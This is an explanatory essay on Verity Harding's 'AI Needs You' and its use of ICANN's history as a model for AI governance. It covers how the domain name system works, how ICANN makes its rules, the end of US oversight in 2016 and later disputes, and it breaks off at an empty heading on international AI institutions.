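# Verity Harding on the early internet, ICANN and the governance of AI

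## Harding, her book, and what ICANN does

Verity Harding is a British technology policy specialist who directs the AI & Geopolitics Project at the University of Cambridge. In *AI Needs You* (2024), she argues that democratic societies have steered powerful new technologies before and can steer artificial intelligence too. The internet is one of her three historical cases, and her main example from it is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). ICANN is a California non-profit, founded in 1998, that coordinates domain names and the other unique identifiers the internet depends on.

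Until 2013 Harding was a special adviser to Nick Clegg, then Britain's deputy prime minister, on digital privacy, national security and human rights, according to Pembroke College, Oxford's *Why AI Needs You*. She then spent a decade at Alphabet, Google's parent company, first as head of security policy for Google in Europe, where she dealt with online extremism and encryption, and later as the first global head of public policy at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. According to her biography at ai@cam, Cambridge's AI initiative, she also co-founded DeepMind's research and ethics unit and the Partnership on AI, which brings AI companies together with outside groups. The Partnership has a mixed membership, as does ICANN, which she later praised in her book.

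Harding began comparing AI with the internet while she was at DeepMind. In 2019 she and the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle held a workshop to test a hunch that people in AI had much to learn from earlier inventions in public policy. Harding described the resulting project in *Lessons from history* (August 2020), a research note from the start of a planned year of research at Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy. Jesus College, Cambridge, where she also held a post, listed her as on secondment from DeepMind. The note's cases include ICANN, the UN Outer Space Treaty, Britain's Warnock committee on embryo research and the European ban on genetically modified crops. Giving a first reading of ICANN, she wrote that Bill Clinton's administration wanted a framework for the early internet, that this suited his centrist "Third Way" politics, and that the government's guiding hand was necessary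 to the result. She also cautioned that past lessons "cannot be simply superimposed onto the present".

Genetically modified crops did not become a chapter, so the book has no case in which governments largely refused a technology. Its three cases are the space race, which produced a treaty between Cold War rivals; IVF (fertilisation outside the body), which led to a national law that grew out of a committee's report; and the internet, which led to ICANN, a body created by neither a treaty nor a parliament. Harding gives two chapters only to the internet. "Purpose and profit" covers the years before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and "Trust and terror" covers the years after.

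Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, objects in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) that Harding's selection of cases starts somewhat arbitrarily with the Second World War and largely keeps to the United States and Britain. Harding deliberately leaves out the atomic bomb because she rejects the habit of likening AI to it, as her publisher, Princeton University Press, points out. The project she now directs continues that argument by challenging the idea of AI as an arms race between the United States and China. She does not always lead with the internet as an example. When the project published a collection of essays in June 2026, she urged policymakers to look to the space race, as Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reported.

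In *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, her summary of the book, Harding explains that her case studies give less room to technical details than to political ones. ICANN requires some technical explanation, though, because the technology accounts for much of the organisation's power and for most of the limits on it.

### How a browser finds a website

Computers on the internet reach one another through numerical addresses, which people find hard to remember. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into those numbers. It spreads the translations across a hierarchy of servers, and the servers at each level mostly hold directions to the level below.

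When someone types www.example.org into a browser, the browser passes the name to a resolver, a server that looks up addresses and often belongs to the user's internet provider. If the resolver has no recent copy of the answer, it queries a root server. The root server holds the root zone, the single master list of top-level domains (the last part of a name, such as .com or .uk), and returns directions to the servers for .org. The resolver queries one of those and gets directions to the servers for example.org. One of these returns the website's numerical address, and the browser connects. The whole process usually takes a fraction of a second. Resolvers also keep answers for a while, so most lookups skip the first steps.

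ICANN runs the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), whose best-known function is managing the root zone. IANA's *Root Zone Management* describes this work as assigning a manager to each top-level domain, recording the technical data that point to its servers and publishing a register of the results. IANA also allocates large blocks of numerical addresses to regional registries, which pass them on to network operators, and keeps the registers of protocol numbers, the agreed codes that let different makers' software work together. One entry, for example, reserves port 443 for secure web traffic. Although this work is clerical, a mistake could cut off a country's websites.

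ICANN relies on other organisations for parts of the process. Verisign, which also runs .com, maintains the root zone under an agreement with ICANN and distributes it to the root servers. Twelve organisations operate these servers, which have thirteen identities, lettered A to M.

The technology would allow somebody to publish a second root zone, identical to the first except that its entry for .org led to a different company's servers. Whoever runs a resolver chooses which root servers it consults, so some resolvers could use the new root while others kept the old one. Two people could then type the same .org name and reach unrelated websites, and neither would see an error message. This doesn't happen because nearly everyone uses the same root, and each network has a strong reason to keep using it as long as the others do. ICANN's position depends on that shared practice at least as much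 as on any legal document.

The same kind of collision can happen on a small scale. Many companies give the machines on their private networks names with made-up endings. If ICANN later granted such an ending to a real registry, traffic meant for an office printer could leak to a stranger's server. In January 2024 IANA therefore provisionally decided to reserve the ending .INTERNAL for private use and asked for public comment. ICANN's board approved the reservation that July.

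### Who makes ICANN's rules

Most decisions about the root involve more money and conflict than .INTERNAL did. ICANN received 1,615 applications when it invited bids for new top-level domains in 2026, according to CircleID, a website on internet infrastructure, and some bidders wanted the same endings. Somebody has to decide which endings may exist and on what terms their owners may sell names.

In ICANN that task falls to several groups with different interests. The domain businesses are the registries, which each run a top-level domain, and the registrars, which sell names to the public. They share a council for generic domains such as .com with commercial users and non-commercial users, such as charities and digital rights groups. The managers of country domains and the regional address registries each have their own organisation. Individual internet users and governments each have an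 advisory committee. The governments' committee has 182 members and 38 intergovernmental organisations as observers, according to *Internet governance in the digital world* (2024) by Sally Costerton, then ICANN's interim chief executive.

ICANN's board has sixteen voting directors. A nominating committee drawn from across the organisation picks eight of them. The generic-domain council, the country-domain managers and the address registries pick two each, and individual users pick one. The chief executive holds the last seat. Governments pick no directors but send a non-voting liaison.

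ICANN's current work on "DNS abuse" shows how it makes rules. Criminals register domain names that look like those of banks or government agencies, use them for a few days and move on. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reported that participants at ICANN's October 2025 meeting in Dublin were working on new policy against such abuse, and that a preliminary report on the issue had already been published. Such a proposal starts with a preliminary report. The generic-domain council then votes on whether to open a formal process. If the council opens one, a working group drawn from the various interests drafts recommendations, the public comments on them, and the council votes again.

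The recommendations then go to the board, which has limited freedom to reject them. If a large enough majority of the council supports them, the board must adopt them unless more than two thirds of its members find them contrary to the interests of ICANN or its community. If the governments' committee gives advice by full consensus, the board needs a 60 percent vote to reject that advice and must then look for a compromise. Once the board adopts a policy, registries and registrars must follow it because their contracts with ICANN require it. ICANN cannot make law, and companies that have no contract with it don't have to follow its policies.

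A registry that believed the new rule had harmed it could still ask for an independent review. Outside arbitrators would then decide whether ICANN had broken its bylaws or articles of incorporation. They would not rule on whether the policy was wise.

Rule-making of this sort is usually called multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments all take part directly. The term is vague enough that, after almost thirty years of practice, the Internet Governance Project's *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024) still asked whether it was a catchword or a real change in how governance works. A rough way to distinguish it from multilateral governance is to look at who has a vote. In multilateral governance only governments do, and they usually make their rules through treaties or UN bodies. A company or charity may lobby the delegates, and sometimes address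 them, but states decide. ICANN nearly reverses this, since governments advise and others decide.

Plain private self-regulation differs from both because an industry writes rules for its own members, and outsiders have no right to a seat or an appeal. AI companies do this when they agree on voluntary safety commitments. ICANN resembles this model more than its admirers sometimes admit. The United States set it up as what Georgia Tech calls a "private-sector manager of the internet's address book", and the domain businesses remain among its most powerful participants. But those businesses share the council with users whose interests often conflict with theirs, and an aggrieved outsider can take ICANN to arbitration. The US government also oversaw the IANA functions until 2016, so ICANN was not purely private for most of its history.

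### What lies outside ICANN's remit

ICANN has a narrow purpose. Its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* bar it from acting outside its mission and from regulating either the services that use the internet's identifiers or "the content that such services carry or provide". The same passage states that ICANN has no regulatory authority from governments. ICANNWiki's *ICANN Bylaws* traces these provisions to an amendment of October 2016.

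If the owner of example.org published lies, sold its visitors' personal data, bought up its competitors and then lost everyone's passwords to hackers, none of this would be ICANN's business. ICANN is concerned with whether the name example.org is unique and whether a lookup leads where the official record says it should. It looks after the security of the naming system, but not of the websites and networks that use it. Courts, data protection authorities and competition regulators may step in, each within its own borders, or nobody may. CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, a hostile article about ICANN, lists content, data, cybersecurity and digital markets as things the organisation was never meant to govern, and ICANN's own leadership would hardly disagree. Costerton warned governments against confusing the internet's technical infrastructure with the content that travels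 over it. Critics of the comparison with AI rely heavily on how narrow ICANN's role is.

The boundary is not always easy to maintain. ICANN defines DNS abuse in a way that avoids judging content, so the definition covers a fake bank login page but generally not a fraudulent investment site with an unremarkable name. The Stimson Center found that some participants think this leaves a serious gap in the defence against scams. Others fear that a wider definition would enable censorship and draw a technical body into politics.

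The war in Ukraine put the boundary under much heavier pressure in 2022, when the Ukrainian government asked ICANN to withdraw Russia's top-level domains, including .ru. ICANN refused. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Revitalising Global Internet Governance*, ICANN and Europe's regional address registry, which had received similar requests, both restated their support for Ukraine but put their duty to keep the internet from splintering first. Deleting .ru from the root zone would eventually have made every .ru site unreachable by name for anyone using the common root, and would have given Russia a strong reason to set up its own root.

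## What Harding credits the early internet's governance with

Harding tells the story of ICANN largely through the career of Al Gore, the junior senator from Tennessee who became Clinton's vice president in 1993. She calls the early internet "a story of convergence", in a passage that Chesterman quotes, because reforming politicians, business magnates and the engineers of the "internet community" came together. Gore fits that story well, since he sponsored the High Performance Computing Act of 1991, which put federal money into research networks, and the 1997 policy paper that led to ICANN carried his name beside Clinton's. But by 1997 the domain name system was well over a decade old, and for most of that time few politicians had any reason to think about it.

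### From Postel's list to ICANN

The computer scientist Jon Postel did think about it. As a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, he took on the list of names and addresses for computers on ARPANET, the Defense Department network from which the internet grew. He kept the job when he moved to the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, and still held it in 1998. Postel did this work, which eventually came to be called the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, under research contracts from the Defense Department.

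Harding presents Postel as running the system almost single-handedly. The main primary source supports her only in part. It is *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), usually called the White Paper, from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. Postel had the authority, but SRI International, a research institute, published his lists. After 1992, the company Network Solutions registered names in .com, .org and .net under an agreement with the National Science Foundation. It also ran the root server from which the other twelve copied the master list every day.

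This arrangement worked while domain names were worth very little. By the mid-1990s they had commercial value, and Network Solutions, which gave them out first come, first served, had no competitor. Companies found that strangers had registered their trademarks, and getting the names back was slow and expensive. From January 1996 some entrepreneurs set up rival registries with their own domain endings, which only a small fraction of internet users could reach.

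Postel tried to settle the matter himself. In May 1996 he proposed up to fifty new registries, each with the exclusive right to as many as three new endings. The Internet Society, a non-profit close to the engineers, endorsed a revised version in principle, but much of the technical community objected. IANA and the Internet Society then organised an ad hoc committee that included the UN's telecommunications and intellectual property agencies. The committee proposed seven new endings, shared by a consortium of competing registrars, and arbitration for trademark disputes. According to NTIA, critics thought the committee had rushed, engineers dominated it and business had too little say. A revised plan did not satisfy them.

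On 1 July 1997 the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, and President Clinton directed the commerce secretary to privatise the internet's naming system. The next day the Commerce Department asked for public comments and received more than 430, running to some 1,500 pages. It published a draft plan, the Green Paper, on 30 January 1998 and received more than 650 further comments. The White Paper followed on 5 June, though it is often dated 10 June, when it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

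Two days before the Green Paper came out, Postel asked the operators of the root servers to copy the master list from his machine instead of from Network Solutions, and eight of them did. Ira Magaziner, the Clinton adviser in charge of internet policy, objected, and after a few days Postel reversed the change and called it a test. That one academic could redirect most of the internet's root with an email was a strong argument for a more formal arrangement.

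The White Paper offered something to most of the parties. The government would hand the naming system to a new private non-profit with an internationally representative board, and it aimed to finish by 30 September 2000. The engineers could expect continuity with Postel's work, and companies that wanted to sell names could expect competition. No UN agency would take charge. ICANN came into existence on 30 September 1998, the day Network Solutions' agreement with the National Science Foundation had been due to expire. In October the Department of Commerce announced a new agreement with the company to move the system towards private management. Postel died that month, aged 55.

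### The government's guiding hand

In her 2020 research note, Harding argued that government had to guide the "facilitation and decision-making" from which ICANN came. The failures of 1996 and 1997 are good evidence for her view. Engineers, companies and international agencies all had a chance to agree on a plan, but none had enough authority to make the others accept one. However, the committee's plan also depended on American consent, because a new domain ending was of little use unless it entered the root zone, which a company maintained under an agreement with the American government. The plan's collapse therefore doesn't prove that the internet community could never have settled the matter alone.

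On paper, the government's role was certainly limited. In the Framework, the White House wanted any necessary law to be "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple", and wanted private bodies to take the lead even where collective standards were necessary. In an order that appears in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997), Clinton likewise told his agencies that the private sector must lead and that government should encourage industry to regulate itself. The White House summary of the Framework promised a "more competitive, market based system" for allocating domain names. The White Paper did not have the force of law.

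NTIA also kept its aims narrow. Some commenters wanted the new system's founding principles to protect human rights and free speech. NTIA declined because existing protections would still apply and its policy covered only the management of names and addresses. The policy did not set up a system of internet "governance". Harding now treats the result as a model of governance, although its designers did not claim it was one.

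The government had much more bargaining power than its documents suggested. It paid for Postel's work, held the agreement with Network Solutions and had a role in operating about half of the root servers. It could issue a statement of policy instead of a law because the two parties that mattered most were already its contractors. A government without such contracts would probably have needed something more forceful than a policy statement to get the same result.

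Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who took part in these arguments, remembers the policy as a deliberate retreat. He told Justin Hendrix (2025), in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, that the administration in effect left the internet community alone in a room to form a corporation everyone could accept. He and Harding disagree less about the facts than about whether to admire the government for declining to regulate, as he does, or for making sure somebody reached a decision, as she does. The Clinton administration did both, since it refused to write the rules but kept the right to approve whoever would write them.

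### Who could take part

Harding also credits the process with making room for people other than technologists, and much of the record supports her. The two consultations drew more than a thousand comments. One of the main complaints about the earlier committee was that engineers had dominated it. The new corporation's structures were supposed to "reflect the functional and geographic diversity of the Internet and its users", according to the extract in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Principles of the White Paper*. In the summer of 1998, businesses, engineers and non-commercial groups met in Virginia, Geneva and Singapore to discuss what the corporation should look like.

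Mueller nevertheless thinks that admirers of ICANN have its history backwards. In a lecture published by the Internet Governance Project, which he leads, he points out that when ICANN was founded people spoke of "privatization" and nobody used the word "multistakeholder". By his account, the newer term came from UN summits of the 1990s, and the internet community adopted it between 2002 and 2005, when governments at another UN summit were challenging ICANN's right to make policy. The term appealed to those governments and helped obscure the fact that ICANN had reduced them to advisers.

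The documents of 1998 support Mueller on the word, though less clearly on the idea. The White Paper begins with Clinton's order to "privatize" the system. But NTIA also described internet users outside the United States as "stakeholders" who wanted to participate, and the Department of Commerce announced that it had invited "the global community of Internet stakeholders" to form the new corporation. In a CircleID essay for ICANN's 25th anniversary, one organiser of the 1998 meetings describes the plan as multistakeholder from the start. That organiser later founded ICANN's non-commercial users' group with Mueller, so two allies describe the same events in different terms. The essay probably applies a later label to something its writer did experience at the time.

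Mueller's more serious objection is that any organisation can invite many people to take part, and what matters is who decides. In 1997 and 1998 many people commented, but the Commerce Department decided. Postel then assembled ICANN's first board "somewhat secretly, somewhat arbitrarily", as Mueller put it to Hendrix. Mueller and others wanted elected directors, and the Commerce Department told ICANN to create a membership that would help choose the board. ICANN delayed for years and reduced the number of elected seats. When it finally held an election, critics such as Karl Auerbach won seats, but by Mueller's account the rest of the board shut them out of decisions. ICANN then abolished the elections.

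Mueller counts thirteen years of internal turmoil before ICANN became stable. In 2002 its own president, Stuart Lynn, called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it. Mueller has a stake in this history, since he was on the losing side of the argument about elections, but he also defends ICANN and has no obvious reason to make its early years look worse than they were.

If he is right, Harding can't use ICANN to show that a democratic government designed a body in which outsiders shared power, because in 1998 the government created a private corporation and only asked it to listen to them. Her lesson still holds in a weaker form, because ICANN held open meetings that outsiders could use. One of its first policies was a procedure that lets trademark owners challenge domain names without going to court. In its first resolution, in 1999, the non-commercial group condemned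 the draft procedure as rushed and unbalanced. According to the essay in CircleID, the board responded within months by adding protections for people who had registered names in good faith.

People who were neither engineers nor representatives of large companies changed a rule that affected millions of domain names. But they did so after ICANN was founded, and reforms that made its board properly answerable to them took far longer. Anyone who wants to copy the participation that Harding admires should probably expect a similar decade of quarrelling.

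### A non-profit in charge of critical infrastructure

Harding's claim that a voluntary non-profit could run critical infrastructure has held up better. According to the anniversary essay, many people expected ICANN to last about six months, and it has lasted more than a quarter of a century. Its directors fought with one another and its president despaired, but browsers could still find websites. Even Mueller, after listing ICANN's failings, concludes that all the known alternatives seem worse.

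ICANN had an easier start than this suggests. It took over a naming system that already worked, and most of the infrastructure stayed with the organisations already running it, including Network Solutions and the other root server operators. ICANN added a way to decide who could sell names and on what terms, which Postel had been unable to settle. Its early record is therefore better evidence that a non-profit can coordinate infrastructure than that one can operate it.

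The American government also remained available to step in for ICANN's first eighteen years, until 2016. If ICANN had collapsed in 2002, the Commerce Department could have given the work to somebody else. Only the years since 2016 test whether a non-profit can do the work without a government behind it.

The word "voluntary" also needs qualifying. Nearly everyone used the same root, so companies had little practical choice about accepting ICANN's contracts, much as shops have little choice about accepting the currency their customers carry.

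### Meetings and leaders

Harding credits much of this to "unglamorous efforts by normal people in meeting rooms trying to make things work". The 1998 meetings fit that description. Tamar Frankel, a Boston University law professor who specialised in mutual funds and had no background in the internet, chaired the opening session in Reston, Virginia. She split the participants into small groups that mixed engineers, businesses and non-commercial users, and allowed each group to report only what its members had agreed on. The organiser recalled in CircleID that people who had been fighting for years found the exercise odd, but that every group came back with something they agreed on.

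Harding also concludes from her cases that technology needs "powerful political leadership", which Chesterman finds hard to reconcile with her call for everyone to take part. He argues that the book has a strong strand of the "great man of history". In its account, three presidents make the space race a success, Mary Warnock and Margaret Thatcher settle the question of embryo research, and Gore has a large role in the early internet.

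Her own text supports a reply. She describes the book as a love letter to democratic policy-making, however slow and unglamorous, as Chesterman himself records in a footnote. In her summary of the book, Harding describes a pattern in which scientists and politicians work together with the public. On this reading, leaders start a process and lend their authority to the result, while many more people do the work in between. Her 2020 note gives a similar account of the Warnock committee, in which the government set up the committee and the committee then built the consensus.

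The history of ICANN supports this reply better than it supports her emphasis on Gore. Gore helped fund the network and put his name to the Framework, but NTIA's account of how the naming system developed mentions Postel repeatedly and never mentions Gore. Officials drafted the policy, more than a thousand commenters argued with it, and people like Frankel tried to turn it into an organisation. Postel is a more awkward case for Harding, because the early system depended on his personal standing, which no committee could have reproduced.

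The reply is less convincing about the "normal people". The organisers in Reston included the president of an internet trade association, and most of those who stayed involved were lawyers, engineers, campaigners or company representatives. Mueller told Hendrix that participation takes time and money, which mainly specialists and businesses that profit from the outcome have. Harding can fairly answer that ICANN was the work of far more people than Gore and Clinton, but few of them resembled the general reader her title addresses.

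## What Harding thinks went wrong

Harding's criticism of the early internet begins with the network itself, which the American government paid for and then passed to private companies with, in her view, little consultation. The naming system at least had two public consultations. According to the BCG Henderson Institute's summary of its podcast interview *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, she described the internet's later history as a move "from open ideals to commercialization and surveillance". Some of her complaints concern ICANN, but others concern matters over which it never had authority.

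### Privatising the network

From 1986 the National Science Foundation paid for NSFNET, a backbone that connected American universities and laboratories. Its rules limited traffic to research and education. A consortium of Michigan universities ran the backbone with IBM and the telephone company MCI. In 1990 these partners set up a non-profit, whose commercial arm soon sold businesses access over the same lines. Competitors complained that the publicly funded contract had given the commercial arm an unfair advantage. Congress held a hearing in March 1992 and changed the law that year to let the foundation support networks that carried commercial traffic. Commercial carriers had taken over by the time the foundation shut the backbone down in April 1995.

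Harding's complaint is fair as far as the general public is concerned. Specialists had discussed commercialisation at a Harvard workshop in 1990, and the foundation circulated its plans for comment, but network operators, universities and companies dominated the discussion. Nobody set up an equivalent of the Warnock committee to ask what the public should get in return for its investment. The government consulted more widely about the domain name system than about the network itself.

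Mueller would probably not call this a fault. He told Hendrix that people should better appreciate what the liberalisation of communications achieved in those years, and that hardly anyone wants the old national monopolies back. ICANN had no part in the decision, since it was founded three years after the backbone closed.

### American oversight after 2000

Harding's next complaint concerns ICANN. The Commerce Department missed its own September 2000 deadline for giving up its role. It renewed its agreement with ICANN several times and kept a separate contract for the IANA functions. ICANN processed each request to change the root zone, NTIA checked that ICANN had followed the procedure and authorised the change, and Verisign edited the root zone file. In June 2005 George W. Bush's administration announced that the United States would keep its role in authorising changes, and gave no end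 date.

Harding connects this reluctance with the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the Bush administration kept control of ICANN. The attacks may help to explain the 2005 announcement, but they can't explain the missed deadline, which passed almost a year before them, while Clinton was still president. Mueller's explanation covers the whole period. He told Hendrix that ICANN was so chaotic in its early years that the American government felt unable to give up control. The Internet Governance Project's *New book declaring independence in cyberspace* (2025), which summarises his history of the transition, attributes the delay only partly to ICANN's instability. The two explanations are compatible, because ICANN's disorder gave Washington a reason to wait and the Bush administration's preoccupation with security after 2001 gave it another.

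It is less clear how much power this oversight gave the United States. Larry Strickling, who headed NTIA from 2009 until 2017, held that the American role was never real control. That is a reasonable description of the routine work, in which NTIA checked changes that other people had requested. The United States could not run the internet through the IANA contract, but it had a good deal of leverage over ICANN. In August 2005, after receiving thousands of letters against a proposed .xxx domain for pornography, the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay a decision. Other governments objected as well, and ICANN did not approve the domain until 2011. In March 2012 NTIA cancelled the bidding for the IANA contract because no bidder, including ICANN, had met its requirements, and ICANN had to apply again. Strickling later recalled, in a discussion recorded by the Internet Governance Forum, that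 people unhappy with ICANN's programme for new domains had asked the American government to step in.

### The revolt in Dubai

Other governments had objected to the American role for years. *Internet Governance and International Law* (Fidler, 2013) recounts that in 2003 China, with support from developing countries, proposed an international internet organisation and an internet treaty. The UN summit where they argued about this produced only the Internet Governance Forum, which can hold discussions but has no power to make decisions. In 2011 India, Brazil and South Africa proposed a UN committee on internet policy, according to APNIC Labs' *Internet Governance*.

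The dispute came to a head in December 2012 in Dubai, where the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, held a conference to revise a 1988 treaty. The treaty, written before the internet was open to the public, sets general principles for connecting national telecommunications networks. The ITU's secretary-general had promised that the conference would work by consensus and would not deal with internet governance.

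Russia nevertheless proposed a new article on the internet. The Russian Federation's *Proposals for the work of the conference* (2012) would have given member states "equal rights to manage the Internet", including the allotment and reclamation of names and addresses, and a sovereign right for each to regulate its "national Internet segment", the networks on its territory. A Russian-led group withdrew a similar proposal during the conference, but The Moscow Times' *Russia Resubmits Internet Control Proposal* (2012) reported that Russia resubmitted it a day later, with China, Saudi Arabia, Algeria, Sudan, Bahrain, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates as co-signers. A draft of 11 December, reproduced in part in Intellectual Property Watch's *WCIT internet issues still in draft new telecom rules* (2012), still had a clause letting states manage the names and numbers used within their territories.

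Harding overstates the aim when she describes it as "disbanding ICANN". The Russian document never mentions ICANN, and the same article gives the private sector and civil society a share in internet governance alongside governments. Mueller's writings from that year show why the point is easy to get wrong. In May, in the Internet Governance Project's *Threat analysis of ITU's WCIT part 1* (2012), he had no doubt that Russia and some other governments would like the ITU to replace ICANN. But he also argued, in a passage the Belfer Center quotes, that the conference was "not in the slightest about taking over the IETF or ICANN" (the IETF is the engineers' standards body). He thought the main dispute was over who pays when data crosses borders.

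Harding's phrase is therefore a better description of what Russia probably wanted than of what it proposed. The treaty could not have dissolved ICANN, which is a California corporation. But Russia's article would have given governments a legal basis for claiming ICANN's work. If enough of them had acted on it, the common root might have broken up, which would have been serious even if ICANN had not been disbanded.

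The final treaty left out Russia's article and did not mention the internet. It contained new provisions on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, which the United States feared governments would use to control content. A non-binding resolution attached to the treaty called for all governments to have "an equal role and responsibility for international internet governance". Of the 144 delegations with voting rights, 89 signed. The signatories included Russia, China, Iran, Indonesia and many African states, as well as two democracies, Brazil and South Korea. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and the members of the European Union refused.

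The count makes the two camps look more solid than they were. The conference's chairman described the 55 as states that either did not want to sign or still needed consultations at home (Khalil, 2012). Egypt was among the countries that warned they could not sign, but it then signed, according to LIRNEasia's *Who signed ITRs and who did not* (2012). In *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Strickling* (2012), Strickling argued that only a fairly small number of governments felt threatened by an open internet. Many others, he said, had ordinary worries about spam, child abuse images and investment, and took them to the ITU because it was the global institution they knew best. He also complained that the chairman had shown his compromise text to only about twenty countries the day before presenting it. If he is right, the intergovernmental process shut out most governments as well as people outside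 government.

### What Snowden changed

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the NSA was collecting data held by American internet companies and that its British counterpart, GCHQ, was tapping undersea cables. Harding thinks the United States and Britain lost their standing as advocates of an open internet as a result. The contrast with their public position was embarrassing. In a 2010 speech, Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, had urged American companies to resist demands for surveillance and censorship from repressive governments. Carnegie Council's *The Global War for Internet Governance* (2014) described the "cognitive dissonance" that advocates of internet freedom felt when they compared her speech with the leaks.

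However, the leaks came six months after the Dubai meeting, so they can't explain the revolt there or the earlier proposals by China in 2003 and by India, Brazil and South Africa in 2011. Some governments no doubt suspected the Americans of spying on them long before Snowden, and this may have hardened their views. But their public complaint was about authority. The United States told everyone else that governments should not run the naming system, yet kept a special role in it for itself. Mueller told Hendrix that other governments beat the Americans "over the head" with this contradiction in Dubai.

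The surveillance did not depend on ICANN either. To read someone's email, an agency needs access to the cable or to the company that stores the message, and authority over the root zone provides neither. Mueller accepts that the surveillance and ICANN had no operational connection, but he thinks it was not entirely unfair to link them politically, because both concerned American dominance of the internet.

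In his account, Dubai first persuaded the Obama administration to let go of ICANN, and Snowden's leaks then added to the pressure. He may slightly overstate Dubai's influence. Strickling's speech on the last day of the conference included many plans for winning over undecided countries, but giving up the IANA contract was not one of them. In October 2013, after the leaks, the heads of ICANN, the IETF and the regional address registries, all organisations Washington had defended in Dubai, issued the Montevideo Statement calling on the United States to step back. Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever* likewise lists the surveillance revelations among the main reasons for the decision. Harding's account is right if it means that Snowden hastened the end of American oversight, but the dispute itself was at least ten years old by then.

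### The handover

On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to end its role and asked ICANN to organise the drafting of a plan. Mueller (2015) explained that the announcement mattered because the IANA functions are one of the few centralised points of control on the internet, and someone could misuse them to interfere with its services. Strickling required the plan to keep the naming system secure and stable, keep the internet open and have broad support, and he would not accept one that put governments or an intergovernmental body in NTIA's place.

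A month later Brazil hosted NETmundial, a conference where governments, companies and civil society discussed the transition and protection against state surveillance. Mueller told Hendrix that speakers queued in separate lines that took turns, so a minister might have to wait for a campaigner.

The drafting took two years. The groups that used the IANA functions for names, addresses and protocol numbers each wrote a proposal, and a committee combined them. Another group worked on how to hold ICANN to account once the Commerce Department gave up its role. According to Mueller, that group had to struggle with ICANN's management and lawyers to get its way. The work took longer than planned, so NTIA extended the contract from September 2015 to September 2016. ICANN's board submitted the finished plan in March 2016, and in June NTIA found that it met the conditions. Under the plan, a new ICANN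 subsidiary would do the technical work, and the groups that make up the ICANN community would gain the power to reject budgets and remove directors.

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, led the opposition in Washington. He argued that Obama was giving the internet away to Russia and China and that censorship would follow. Donald Trump's presidential campaign came out against the plan in September 2016. Congress had already barred NTIA from spending money on the handover, but the ban was due to lapse with the budget at the end of that month, and Cruz failed to get it renewed. Four states then sued, but on 30 September a federal judge in Texas refused to stop the transition, and the contract expired that night.

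Strickling replied to Cruz that the United States could not give away control it had never had. Steve DelBianco of the trade association NetChoice argued to Congress that the special American role had made ICANN a target for other governments rather than protecting it from them, and NetChoice's *The Myth of US Government “Protection” Of the Open Internet* repeats the point. The record since Dubai supports DelBianco. Strickling's argument is slightly overstated, since a role with no power would hardly have taken two years of negotiation to replace.

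The handover removed one grievance but did not settle the wider dispute. In *Internet Governance* (2026), the Internet Society says some nations are still trying to move control to purely intergovernmental bodies.

### Ukraine's request

The best-known test of ICANN's independence came on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to withdraw Russia's domains and shut down the root servers in Russia. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, replied within days that it had no authority to impose sanctions.

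Mueller treats ICANN's refusal to remove .ru at Ukraine's request in 2022 as proof of its neutrality under geopolitical pressure. Before 2016, the removal would have needed NTIA's authorisation, so Ukraine would have had good reason to lobby Washington, and Russia would have seen either answer as American policy. By 2022 ICANN could refuse in its own name, even though most Western governments sympathised with Ukraine.

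The case does not settle whether ICANN could refuse an American order to remove the domains, because the American government did not give one. Independence meant that no government had to approve ICANN's decision, but ICANN is still a California corporation and has to obey American law, including sanctions law.

Mueller also lists ICANN's own faults, including cumbersome policymaking and a slow response to the European Union's data protection law. Registrars had long published the names and contact details of people who bought domain names, because their contracts with ICANN required it. ICANN did not adopt temporary rules to limit this until May 2018, days before the law took effect. Mueller also lists the attempted sale of the .org registry to a private equity firm. ICANN blocked that sale in 2020, after California's attorney general urged it to. Many charities welcomed the result, but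 it also showed how much influence an American official could still have.

### Data, trust and the price of openness

Harding's last complaint is about business. She argues that the discovery that internet companies made money by harvesting personal data deepened the distrust Snowden had caused, and that as a result, in a passage Chesterman quotes, "Artificial Intelligence is being built in an environment of shattered trust". Consent of the Networked's *Rebooting Internet Freedom* connects this commercial problem to the governmental one, describing platforms that gather data for targeted advertising as "easy conduits" for governments that want to track their critics. The NSA could obtain so much from a handful of American companies partly because those companies had already collected it.

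ICANN caused none of this, because its remit covers only names and addresses, as the Morning Star points out in a generally friendly review of her book. Even if ICANN had been free of American oversight from the start, it could not have stopped Facebook's data collection or GCHQ's cable-tapping.

Chesterman's objection is harder to answer. He grants that decentralised control may have preserved freedom and encouraged innovation, but points out that the same openness allowed the spread of tools that "enhance surveillance, monetize human attention, and replace human labor". If so, Harding can't simply praise the early internet's governance for its openness and treat surveillance and data harvesting as a later betrayal of it.

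This criticism goes too far when applied to ICANN. A single root zone makes every website reachable, whether it belongs to an advertising company or an encyclopedia, and telephone companies and secret services managed to spy on people over much more closed networks. The criticism applies much better to the policy that produced ICANN. The Clinton administration's 1997 Framework also favoured industry self-regulation for personal privacy. Officials at least insisted on a new institution for domain names, with open meetings and, eventually, a means of appeal, but they created nothing comparable for personal data, and the companies largely wrote their own rules.

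## What the comparison implies for international AI institutions

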